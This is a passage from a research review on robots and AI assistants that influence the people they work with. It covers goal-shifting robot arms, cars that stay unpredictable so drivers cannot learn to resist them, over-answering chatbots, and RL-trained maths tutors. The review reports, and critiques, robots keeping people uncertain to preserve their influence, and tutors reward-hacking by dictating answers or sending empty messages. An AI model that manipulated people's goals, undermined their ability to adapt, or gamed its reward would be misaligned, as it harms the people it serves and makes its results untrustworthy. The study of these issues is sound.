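In this method, $\theta_H$ can also stand for the operator's goal or how they like the arm to move. Tian and colleagues ran two more simulations in which the robot's reward had no term for teaching. In one, a person wanted to put an object in one of three trays and hadn't noticed that only one had enough room. In the other, a person wanted the arm to go straight to a cup, although a grasp was more likely to succeed if the arm first moved above the cup and then came down. The robot was rewarded for doing the task the right way, with little effort and little departure from the person's commands.

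The robot pushed hard early on, changed what the simulated person wanted, and then had little left to do. A comparison robot that treated the person's wishes as fixed did not push hard enough to change them. It kept incurring a penalty for the conflict until it yielded to the person's commands.

The penalty for departing from the operator's commands helps explain this. It is meant to limit interference, but the robot can reduce it either by doing what the operator asks or by changing what the operator asks for. Only a robot that models human learning can plan to do the second, which incurs less total penalty over a long enough horizon. The penalty therefore helps create an incentive to influence the operator, like the one Krueger and colleagues described for recommenders.

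The result also depends on how the simulated people learn. One version assigned a probability to each tray and treated the arm's movements as evidence about which was the right one. In an invented example with two trays, suppose this person starts out 80% in favour of the full tray and 20% in favour of the empty one. The arm then makes a movement that is four times as likely if the empty tray is right. The odds in favour of the full tray fall from 4:1 to even, and a second such movement leaves the person 80% in favour of the empty tray. They change their mind because of movements that the robot partly caused, without ever learning that the first tray is full. A real operator might instead decide that the arm was faulty and push back.

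Tian and colleagues did not test this on people, and other evidence is thin. In *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (Newman, Biswas and colleagues, 2020), a robot used people's eye movements to predict which object they would choose. It then moved towards that object, moved away from it or stayed still. Newman and colleagues report trends and participants' comments suggesting that the movement affected how people decided, which is weaker evidence than a clear effect on their choices would be.

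### The assumption that the robot knows best

When the robot teaches people about drift, the target $\theta^*$ is a fact about the arm. If the designers got it wrong, operators would start missing what they were aiming for and could find out why. When the robot influences goals, $\theta^*$ is instead whatever the designers decided the person should want. Tian and colleagues say they assume the robot "knows best" which goal or way of moving will succeed.

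The assumption is easy to accept in the tray example, because the person presumably wants the object to fit. Tian and colleagues note that one could say the person's subgoal changes while their underlying goal stays the same, but they expect robots will often fail to represent this distinction. Suppose instead that an operator chooses the far tray because a colleague collects from it, but the designers have set $\theta^*$ to the nearer tray. The same program would push the operator towards the nearer tray, and if it succeeded, the lack of conflict afterwards would look like good teamwork.

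One way to distinguish correcting a belief from changing a goal is to give the person the information and see what they choose. Someone who learns that a tray is full has a reason to switch, and that reason remains after the robot is gone. The operator with the waiting colleague would keep choosing the far tray no matter how clearly the robot showed that the other one was nearer. Even when a robot influences beliefs, the aim is not always to make them accurate. For example, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) penalizes a self-driving car when a human driver comes to see it as likely to give way, because drivers who believe that are less likely to yield.

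A robot can also suggest a goal and let the person refuse. In *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026), a person carries an object to one of four places, where a robot meets them to take it. The robot suggests the place closest to itself by moving towards a point between that place and the one the person seems to be heading for. If the person keeps to their original course, the robot slows down, asks which of the two places they want and follows the answer. Bo and colleagues tested this with 30 people and show one trial in which a participant changed course before the robot had to ask. The robot makes its suggestion whatever the person's reason for choosing another place.

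The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) adapts when a person changes their goal. To identify the goal, the robot takes actions that would help with many of the possible goals. Since no action can be repeated, the person is left with actions that serve fewer goals, and their choice among these reveals more about what they want. The robot influences what the person does next in order to learn their goal, not to replace it.

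## Robots whose influence fades as people adapt

Someone who meets the same robot many times can learn what it will do and plan around it. People who worked with Hong and colleagues' cooking agent met it too few times to have much chance of doing this. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) had people encounter the same self-driving car dozens of times and found that its influence faded. They first tried to prevent this by making robots less predictable. Later, in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, they had robots plan for how people would adapt.

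### Influence defined by the robot's reward

*A Unified Framework* formally defines a robot's new policy as influential if it earns the robot more expected reward than the original policy did and the human responds by changing their own policy. Accidental changes count only if they benefit the robot, so the definition is closer to steering than to influence in the broad sense.

Neither condition mentions whether the human ends up better or worse off. A car that slows a driver before a hidden queue meets the definition, and so does a car that holds the driver up to get past first. In the driving experiments, the two sides were close to being opponents. Leaving out a penalty for driving off the road, the rewards for the robot and the human were

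$$r_R = -v_H - 10c \qquad\qquad r_H = v_H - 100c$$

where $v_H$ is the human's speed and $c$ is 1 if the cars collide and 0 otherwise. The researchers describe the car's purpose as keeping drivers at a safe speed. But the reward contains no speed limit, so the car would earn more if the driver stopped altogether, and more still if they reversed.

### Why the merge works at first

If each driver's best move depends on what the other will do, their reasoning about each other can go on forever. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) explains that engineers avoid this by treating the encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts and a follower observes and responds. The robot is the leader and, like Sadigh and colleagues' merging car, picks the plan that earns it the most reward given the human's best response.

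Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver makes 10 units of progress by holding their speed and 6 by braking. If the car merges and the driver doesn't brake, they crash and the driver scores $10 - 100 = -90$. Braking scores 6, so the model predicts that the driver will brake. Given that prediction, the car would score −6 by merging and −10 by staying in its lane, so it merges.

A driver who expects the merge can act first and speed up to close the gap. The car then has to respond, and it stays out because that scores −10, while merging and crashing scores −20. The rewards haven't changed, but the driver has become the leader. The car still models the driver as a follower at every new encounter, so it keeps predicting that the driver will brake.

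Holding speed makes sense only if the driver is confident that the car will back off. If the car backs off with probability $q$, holding speed scores $100q - 90$ on average, which beats braking only when $q$ is above 0.96. A few encounters with a car that always avoids a crash could give a driver that confidence.

### Thirty-six encounters with the same car

To test this, Sagheb and colleagues had 45 people online and 10 in person meet a leader-follower car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. The in-person participants drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants first practised without the leader-follower car until they reached expert-level scores, so that later gains would not come only from better driving.

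Online participants passed the car more often in their last encounter than in their first. The change was significant on the highway (Z = −4.583) and at the intersection (Z = −3.838). Dividing Z by the square root of the number of participants gives effect sizes of about 0.68 and 0.57, which are large by the usual rule of thumb. Their behavior did not change significantly at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded at the start.

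The in-person drivers got further in their last encounter than in their first on all three roads. The average gain was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the gains (t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001), although this counts each of the ten drivers three times, once per road. The study had no comparison group driving with a car that didn't try to influence them, so some of the change may have come from drivers growing bolder in a simulator where a crash only lost them points.

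People also learn to take advantage of a cautious car. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) paid people to cross a one-lane bridge quickly over 20 rounds, with a self-driving car coming the other way. In the control group, the car backed off whenever a person drove onto the bridge out of turn. Sixteen of the 18 people forced it back at least once, and all 16 did it again.

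Evidence from real roads is less direct. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 occasions when a driver cut in front of a Waymo self-driving car with 3,172 involving another human-driven vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven vehicles, and a similar difference remained among cars at similar speeds. Drivers may be exploiting the Waymo cars' caution, or they may have correctly judged that the cars brake reliably. Each recording lasts about nine seconds, so the data can't show an individual driver learning.

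### Making the robot harder to predict

Sagheb and colleagues tried three ways of making the robot less predictable. The simplest adds random noise to its movements, within limits meant to prevent crashes. Another rewards it for varying its path from one encounter to the next. The third rewards it for keeping the person unsure about its priorities:

$$R = \sum_t r_R^t + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(b^{i+1})$$

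Here $b^{i+1}$ is the person's belief at the next encounter about whether the robot is trying to avoid a collision. $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the person considers every possibility equally likely, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the merging example, a driver who is only 90% sure that the car will back off is better off braking, so a little doubt is enough to preserve the car's influence.

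In simulation, the third method slowed all five types of driver more than the ordinary leader-follower car or the noisy one. The researchers then tested it on 11 people, who walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while a drone crossed their path. Each person had 25 encounters with an ordinary leader-follower drone and 25 with the unpredictable one. The ordinary drone always yielded when the person came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable drone switched at random between yielding early and yielding only when the person was very close.

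The unpredictable drone spent much less time reversing to let people pass (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001). But reversing time depends on the drone's own rule as well as on the person, so a drone that waits longer before yielding may reverse less even if nobody changes their behaviour. The study's evidence that influence fades is also weak, because the increase in the ordinary drone's reversing time between the first eight and last eight encounters was not significant (p = 0.09). *A Unified Framework* reports the same experiment with a new name for the method, so it is not a second test.

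### Planning for how a driver will adapt

The 2025 framework has two hidden variables, the driver's current strategy, $z$, and the rule by which that strategy changes, $\phi$. For example, the rule may be that the driver becomes defensive whenever the car merges. After many merges, the driver may replace this rule with one that leads them to speed up. Earlier methods, including Xie and colleagues' air hockey agent, tracked changes in $z$ but treated $\phi$ as fixed.

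The robot can observe where both cars are, but it has to infer $z$ and $\phi$, which makes the problem a mixed-observability decision process. The robot assigns a probability to each of several possible kinds of driver and revises those probabilities as it watches the person drive. Before acting, it estimates how each kind of driver would respond to an action now and how that action would change their later responses. An exact solution is often impractical, so the researchers used a program that approximates it.

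The researchers first tried this on simulated drivers who became assertive if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. These drivers became defensive again after a crash. A car that merges every time soon makes such a driver assertive, but one that anticipates the change can merge less often. Over 100 encounters, the planning car held drivers back more than the leader-follower car and had fewer collisions. But the test favoured the planning car because they had given it the same two kinds of driver to choose between.

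They then tested it on 20 people in a driving simulator. Each person had 30 encounters on a highway and 30 at an intersection with each of three cars: the leader-follower car, the same car with random noise, and the planning car. On both roads, drivers made less progress with the planning car than with either of the others (p < 0.001). The reported statistics imply that the type of car accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in progress on the highway and 4% at the intersection. The planning car also had fewer collisions than either of the others at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

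The planning car was not rewarded for being unpredictable, yet participants found it harder to predict than the other two cars and felt they had to change their own driving more. Random noise alone did not produce the same effect, perhaps because drivers could still work out the car's general plan despite small variations in steering and speed.

### What unpredictability costs

In a follow-up study, Mun and colleagues, including Sagheb, measured whether people trusted such cars. Thirty people had 20 encounters with each of three merging cars. One made clear that it would give way, one behaved unpredictably, and one switched from the first approach to the second when people began to take advantage of it. On a seven-point scale, median trust was 5 for the transparent car, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the one that switched. Drivers made more and more progress against the transparent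 car, while the switching car limited their progress about as well as the unpredictable one.

Mun and colleagues found that simulated drivers got just as far against an assertive but predictable car as against the transparent car that gave way. They concluded that influence depends on being unpredictable rather than on seeming assertive. But they had programmed the drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when certain, so the result largely follows from that assumption.

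Cooper and colleagues found that a predictable car could influence real people if it responded to bad behaviour. In their experimental group, the car followed the right-of-way rules unless the person had forced it back in the previous round. In that case, it sounded its horn and blocked the bridge long enough to cut the person's pay for the round to about two cents, out of a possible 13. Of the 31 people who forced this car back at least once, 14 never did it again. The researchers found that without the horn, people did not understand why the car behaved this way. The car's influence depended on people learning its rule, whereas Sagheb and colleagues' drone kept its influence because its rule was hard to learn.

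Unpredictability can also reduce the robot's reward when its interests overlap with the person's. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) analysed a leader that follows a fixed but partly random strategy, and a follower who estimates that strategy from past encounters. A pedestrian, for example, might remember how often a car has stopped. The leader loses reward while the follower is still learning. After $k$ encounters, the upper bound on this loss is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many encounters. A leader that always acts the same way loses nothing after the first encounter. In a driving simulation with human participants, the car also received more reward when its strategy was less random.

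Even teammates with the same goal can sometimes do better if the robot hides information. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) give the example of a person and a robot building a tower when the person doesn't know which blocks the robot can reach. The robot needs time to show what it can do, and the person may be slow to understand. Across studies with 43 participants, people earned more with robots that withheld such information during short interactions. This advantage comes from having little time to learn, so the finding doesn't support keeping people uncertain over dozens of encounters.

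### Adaptation as a defence

Learning to predict a robot gives people some protection against its influence. A driver who has seen the car merge a dozen times can refuse to brake for it the next time without knowing anything about its reward. This protection is limited because the driver has to notice what the car is doing and have a reason to resist it. In these studies, participants had scores that reminded them of that reason.

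A robot that plans to keep its influence works against this defence. When a driver learns to get around the robot, its reward falls, so it benefits from preventing that learning or making it less useful. In the drone study, the method worked by keeping people unsure whether the drone was trying to avoid hitting them. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that such robots may mislead people, which raises the question of whether this influence is covert.

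*A Unified Framework* responds that robots will inevitably influence the people around them, and that leaving this influence unregulated can also do harm. For example, cars that repeatedly merge in front of people may make them drive more aggressively, which a robot could avoid by anticipating it. The lower number of collisions at the intersection gives this argument some support. But the experiments did not measure how people drove around anyone else or afterwards. Much of what looked like aggression was people refusing to give way to a car that earned reward by slowing them down.

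The planner also avoids making drivers aggressive only when their aggression lowers its own reward. To make it protect drivers, designers would have to include its effects on them in that reward. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) simulates a simple version of this. A selfish car merges into a small gap and forces the driver behind to brake, while the most courteous version leaves the driver enough room to maintain speed. A long-term planner with a reward like this would gain less from keeping drivers uncertain, and drivers would have less reason to work around it.

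## Assistants that answer at once and leave people less able alone

The cars in Sagheb and colleagues' experiments earned reward by slowing drivers down. A chatbot that does a student's homework gets no reward when the student fails to learn fractions, and nobody designed it to have that effect. But it can still hold back the student's learning, because people learn many skills by working through problems, and an assistant that answers at once does that work for them.

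Saying that someone is less able requires a comparison. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes $K_0$ for what a person can do unassisted before a period of AI use and $K_1$ for what they can do afterwards, so the change in skill is

$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$$

Trials compare the results of people who used AI with those of people who didn't. Suppose a student's test score rises from 40 to 60 with an AI assistant, while similar students without AI go from 40 to 70. Because of the assistant, the student scored 10 points lower than they would have without it, even though they forgot nothing they knew before.

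### What a score for each reply leaves out

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, compare chatbots with mentors. A mentor whose student keeps asking for solutions eventually notices that the student isn't learning and helps in a different way. Current assistants, which Liu and colleagues call short-term collaborators, answer almost anything at once.

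Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 1 for a full answer and 0.8 for a hint, because users like hints a little less. Over 12 homework questions, it earns 12 by answering and 9.6 by hinting. The student then takes an exam without the assistant. The exam result affects neither total, so training favours full answers no matter how much the student would have learned from hints.

Even an assistant that maximized its total reward over all 12 replies would still give answers, because that reward doesn't measure what the student can do alone. If the score also counted return visits, a student who couldn't manage without help might raise it more, and the side effect would become an influence incentive. Designers can avoid this by rewarding a tutor for what its students later do without help, but developers train many general assistants partly on users' approval of their replies.

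### Better practice scores and worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two chatbots on nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the four 90-minute maths classes. In each, a teacher explained a topic, and students practised and then took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards grades. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

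During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group and the GPT Base group scored 17% lower, so practice scores were a poor measure of learning.

The experiment doesn't show that hints alone made the difference. GPT Tutor was also given the correct solutions, whereas GPT Base had to work them out and was right only 51% of the time. Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer, so some were copying mistakes. Bastani and colleagues detected no deficit with GPT Tutor, but they could have missed a small one.

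The students did not notice the effect. Those with GPT Base felt they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, even high-achieving students who used AI were too optimistic. Unlike the drivers who learned to resist a merging car, a student who doesn't notice a loss has no reason to change how they use the assistant.

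### Fractions and reading with an assistant that has the answers

Liu and colleagues ruled out wrong answers as an explanation by giving their assistant, GPT-5, each fraction problem and its solution. In their first experiment, people recruited online solved 12 fraction problems with or without the assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither mistakes nor skipping affected their pay, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of low persistence.

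The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. The table gives average results on the three unassisted problems at the end, for people who had used AI and people who had not.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI / no AI | Skipped: AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (fractions) | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
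| Second (fractions) | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Third (reading) | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore kept weaker participants of the kind excluded from the control group.

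In the second experiment, they instead tested everyone on three easy problems before the assistant appeared. They excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the difference in skipping was not (p = 0.239). The third experiment also screened people beforehand and found significant differences in both problems solved and skipping. It provides the best evidence that the assistant reduced persistence, because the first experiment's skipping result has the same exclusion problem as its result for problems solved.

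People may also have been reacting to the assistant's sudden removal. In the second and third experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions or test-taking tips and removed it at the same point. But losing tips is a smaller disappointment than losing an assistant that does the work. Someone who skips a problem right after losing the assistant, with no money at stake, might try as hard as anyone the next morning.

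Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons persistence might fall. Fast answers may change how long people expect a task to take, so that working alone feels harder. People who don't struggle through problems may also never find out what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

### Why answer-seekers and hint-seekers are not a fair comparison

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Asking for hints may protect people from the harm, but these results don't establish that it does.

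But people chose how to use the assistant, and whatever led them to ask for answers may also have led them to do worse later. Someone who was tired or wanted to finish quickly would probably do both. The groups scored similarly on the three problems at the start, but those were easy, one-step problems that may not have revealed differences in ability or motivation.

The 12% who reported not using the assistant show how much this self-selection could matter. They had worked without AI, much like the control group, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 points higher, at 89%. The assistant can hardly explain that difference. More likely, they were already more capable or more determined, and removing them from the AI group lowers the average of those who remain. To find out whether hints protect skill, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one of two equally accurate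 assistants, one that gives hints and one that gives answers.

### Programmers who meet fewer errors

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning at work by asking 52 experienced programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower (p = 0.01). They did not finish the tasks significantly faster either, partly because some spent as long as 11 minutes composing questions.

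The quiz gap was largest for debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for those with AI, and had to work out what had gone wrong. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which the quiz tested. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

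Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant. Average quiz scores ranged from 24% for people who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code to 86% for people who had it write the code and then asked questions to understand it. The highest-scoring group had two people, and no group had more than seven. Like the answer-seekers and hint-seekers, these programmers chose their own approach, so this comparison has the same weakness.

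In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve puzzles in which they put six objects in order. In the middle phase, some could spend a small part of their bonus to have an AI reveal an object's position, at either a low or a high price. Between the first and last phases, both without AI, people who had been offered cheap help improved by 1.32 correctly placed objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for those offered expensive help and 1.95 for those offered none. The difference between cheap help and none was significant only at the lenient 0.10 level in a one-sided test. Final accuracy did not differ between the groups, so any harm was to speed.

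In the experiment, people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. Wu and colleagues also found that AI users later did worse alone than their assisted scores suggested. An employer or teacher who sees only assisted work is likely to overestimate how well people can work alone.

### Help that comes too early

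In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured when language models step in. A small model played a student working through maths, programming and brain-teaser problems. Another model played the teacher and saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait or send one message.

On average, the four models tested as teachers interrupted on 90% of problems, after seeing 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded without it. When the models could see the whole attempt and whether the answer was right, they interrupted fewer than 3% of successful attempts. This suggests that they interrupt largely because they can't predict whether the student will succeed and don't wait for the outcome.

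Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to play the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. When they saw the reasoning piece by piece, people stepped in on 74% of attempts and the models on 94%. People stepped in after seeing about three quarters of the reasoning, and the models after about a quarter. People gave away the full solution in 5% of their messages, and the models in 14%.

The models' interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one in 26% of cases and did the reverse in 5%, but they did not reliably help the simulated student with a new problem of the same kind. This lack of transfer is weak evidence about human learning, because the student only received a transcript of the earlier problem and did not practise between problems. Its results also did not improve when it saw the earlier problem without a teacher's help.

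People may also need to learn when an assistant is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 74 studies in which people made decisions with AI advice. They measured whether a person with AI did better than the better of the two alone. Only ten of the studies included conditions in which people received the correct answer after each case.

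When people received both the AI's explanations and this feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone, by 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback lets people find out which explanations to trust. But none of the studies varied feedback at random, and the estimate for explanations with feedback is so imprecise that there may be no benefit. The re-analysis also measured how well people did with AI, so it doesn't show whether they became more capable without it.

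### Evidence that assistants can teach

Some trials find that AI help improves unassisted performance. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access. Here too, participants had chosen how to use the assistant.

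*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 people in which those who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. Giving less help isn't always better. Fan cites a semester-long trial with 329 students in which 12.1% revised their work after only prompts to reflect, compared with 27.5% when the prompts came with direct advice.

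These results show that AI help does not always harm learning. They do not contradict the harm that Bastani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found, because the studies differed in the assistants and in how people used them.

### Testing people weeks or years later

Most of the trials that found harm used short sessions, from about 15 minutes in Liu and colleagues' experiments to 90 minutes in the Turkish classes, and tested people straight away. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects would last for hours or days, or grow or shrink with daily use. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use, which is weak evidence that the effects stay the same with longer use.

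Few studies follow people for longer. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent learning to solve word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% in college, 31.3% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. On a separate placement test, response times for the two kinds of problem diverged only when students were unsupervised.

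College students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems on supervised questions that checked what they remembered. If they had previously got 70% right, they would now get about 64%. The estimate ranges from 2% to 44%, and the records don't show who used AI. But the odds rose sharply without supervision, and that difference is hard to explain by a change in the students or the curriculum.

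Chatbot companies have far more data, but their records cover only what people ask for and receive, not what they can do afterwards. Fan therefore concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population. The proposed remedy is to link consenting users' records to their results on later tests without AI, while randomly varying whether the assistant gives answers, hints or feedback. Such tests need supervision, because in an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway.

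### Skills that people may not need

A lower unassisted score matters less if the person will always have the assistant. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. Shen and Tamkin partly accept this argument. They left code writing out of their quiz because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes, but they tested debugging, code reading and concepts because people need these to check AI-written code. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, likewise argues that people will need coding skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings. This reason for keeping the skills applies only while people do the checking.

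Liu and colleagues make a different argument about fractions and reading. A calculator can do the arithmetic, but a student who doesn't understand fractions will struggle to learn algebra. The argument applies more clearly to schoolchildren than to the adults in their experiments, who had learned fractions long ago.

The person's goal matters too. A programmer who needs Trio for one afternoon may be glad not to learn it, while a student preparing for an exam wants to be able to work alone. Shen and Tamkin point out that ChatGPT and Claude Code offer learning modes for people who want to build skill. Liu and colleagues doubt that such options will help more than a little, because people can still get a quick answer whenever the work gets hard.

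## Tutors trained to raise what students can do alone

Designers can also train a tutor whose reward depends on what the student can do afterwards. Such a tutor faces the assistance dilemma, a term the education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven introduced in 2007. A student who gets too little help stays stuck, but one who gets too much learns little because the tutor did the work. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) used RL to train a family of language-model tutors called Eduardo in *The Assistance Dilemma*. Eduardo earns a high reward only when its partner changes, as did the robot arm that was rewarded for correcting its operator's beliefs.

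### Practising on a simulated student

Eduardo learned by tutoring another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in conversations about maths problems. The tutor sees the problem and the conversation so far but not the solution, which it has to work out itself. It also has to infer what the student has misunderstood. A conversation lasts up to 11 tutor messages and 10 student messages, unless the tutor ends it sooner. The reward arrives only at the end, so the tutor can be rewarded for a question that helps several messages later.

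Other researchers have told a model to act confused, which produces staged mistakes. Macina and colleagues didn't do this with their student model, because it already makes plenty of real mistakes. On average, fewer than 30% of its unaided attempts succeed. They also kept its parameters frozen during training, so Eduardo can't earn reward by gradually making the student easier to teach.

The student's test is a variant of the tutored problem that needs the same method. In one of the 8,671 pairs, the tutored problem is to find $m^2 - 2m + 1$, where $m$ is a root of $x^2 - 2x - 7 = 0$, and the test is to find $r^2 - 5r + 10$, where $r$ is a root of $x^2 - 5x - 4 = 0$. A student who noticed that $m^2 - 2m$ must equal 7 can use the same idea on the test, while one who only remembers that the first answer was 8 can't.

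Before any tutoring, the student attempts the variant 16 times, and the share of correct attempts is its pre-test score. After the conversation, the student makes another 16 attempts. It can reread its own messages from the conversation, but "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote, so the tutor's explanations help on the test only if they led the student to write down something useful.

### The gain and the two gates

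Macina and colleagues turn the two scores into a normalized learning gain:

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{1 - \text{pre}} & \text{if post} > \text{pre} \\[2mm] \text{post} - \text{pre} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A student who rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has improved by 0.3 out of a possible 0.6, which counts as a gain of 0.5. A fall from 0.4 to 0.3 counts as a loss of 0.1, without any division. Dividing gains by the room for improvement keeps the tutor from earning less reward because a student started with a higher score. Dividing losses the same way would penalize small drops heavily, since a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 would count as a loss of 0.33.

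The formula enlarges gains but not losses, so random changes produce a small positive reward on average. Suppose a conversation teaches nothing, and chance takes the student from 0.4 to 0.5 half the time and to 0.3 the other half. The formula converts these changes to about 0.17 and −0.1, which average slightly above 0.03.

Two gates decide whether the tutor receives this gain at all. A separate language model reads the conversation and votes three times on each gate. The factual gate fails if the tutor says something false, rejects a correct step or leaves a student's mistake standing. The handover gate fails if the tutor states the answer before the student reaches it, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves only arithmetic to do. Phrasing the key step as a question counts as giving it away. The full reward is

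$$R = \begin{cases} e\,\Delta & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta > 0 \\ \Delta & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta \le 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if either gate fails} \end{cases}$$

where $e$ is a discount for length. It stays at 1 as long as each message has at most 150 tokens (words or parts of words) and the private reasoning behind it at most 512. If every message were 300 tokens long, $e$ would be 0.5 and a gain of 0.5 would earn only 0.25. The fixed penalty has an odd consequence. When a student's score falls by 0.3, a tutor that kept to the rules receives −0.3, while one that broke them receives −0.2.

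The answer to one problem doesn't solve another, so Macina and colleagues tested whether the handover gate was necessary. They trained a four-billion-parameter version of Eduardo without either gate. It handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the same model trained with the gates. The students' average gains were almost equal, at 0.23 and 0.25. The simulated student gained about as much from copying a solution as from constructing one, so training without the gates didn't penalize the tutor for giving solutions away, and it kept doing so. Each version was trained only once.

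Tutors also found ways around the test during development. Some told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it. The masking didn't remove answers from the student's own messages, so the answer stayed in. Others sent messages with no content and received reward for progress the student made unaided. The factual gate now also fails tutors that dictate answers or make no attempt to teach.

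### An earlier tutor with a penalty for telling

An overlapping team had used a different test the year before. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, retested the student on the same problem with the whole conversation in view. The tutor could therefore raise the score by stating the answer. To discourage this, they subtracted a penalty, $\lambda$, whenever a judge model objected to the teaching:

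$$r = s - \lambda\,(1 - q)$$

Here $s$ is the share of correct attempts after the conversation, and $q$ is 1 if the judges accept the teaching and 0 if any of them objects. Suppose a student would succeed 60% of the time after good hints and 95% of the time after hearing the answer. Giving the answer then earns a higher reward, despite the penalty, if $\lambda$ is below 0.35. On a problem where hints work less well, the penalty would have to be larger to discourage this, so any single value of $\lambda$ is a compromise.

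Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.5 cut the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution from 89.5% to 5.4%, but it also reduced the gain in the student's solve rate from 36.2 to 21.2 percentage points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty that replaced the whole reward, much like Eduardo's gates. The larger change in 2026 was to the test, and it removed most of the benefit of giving away the solution.

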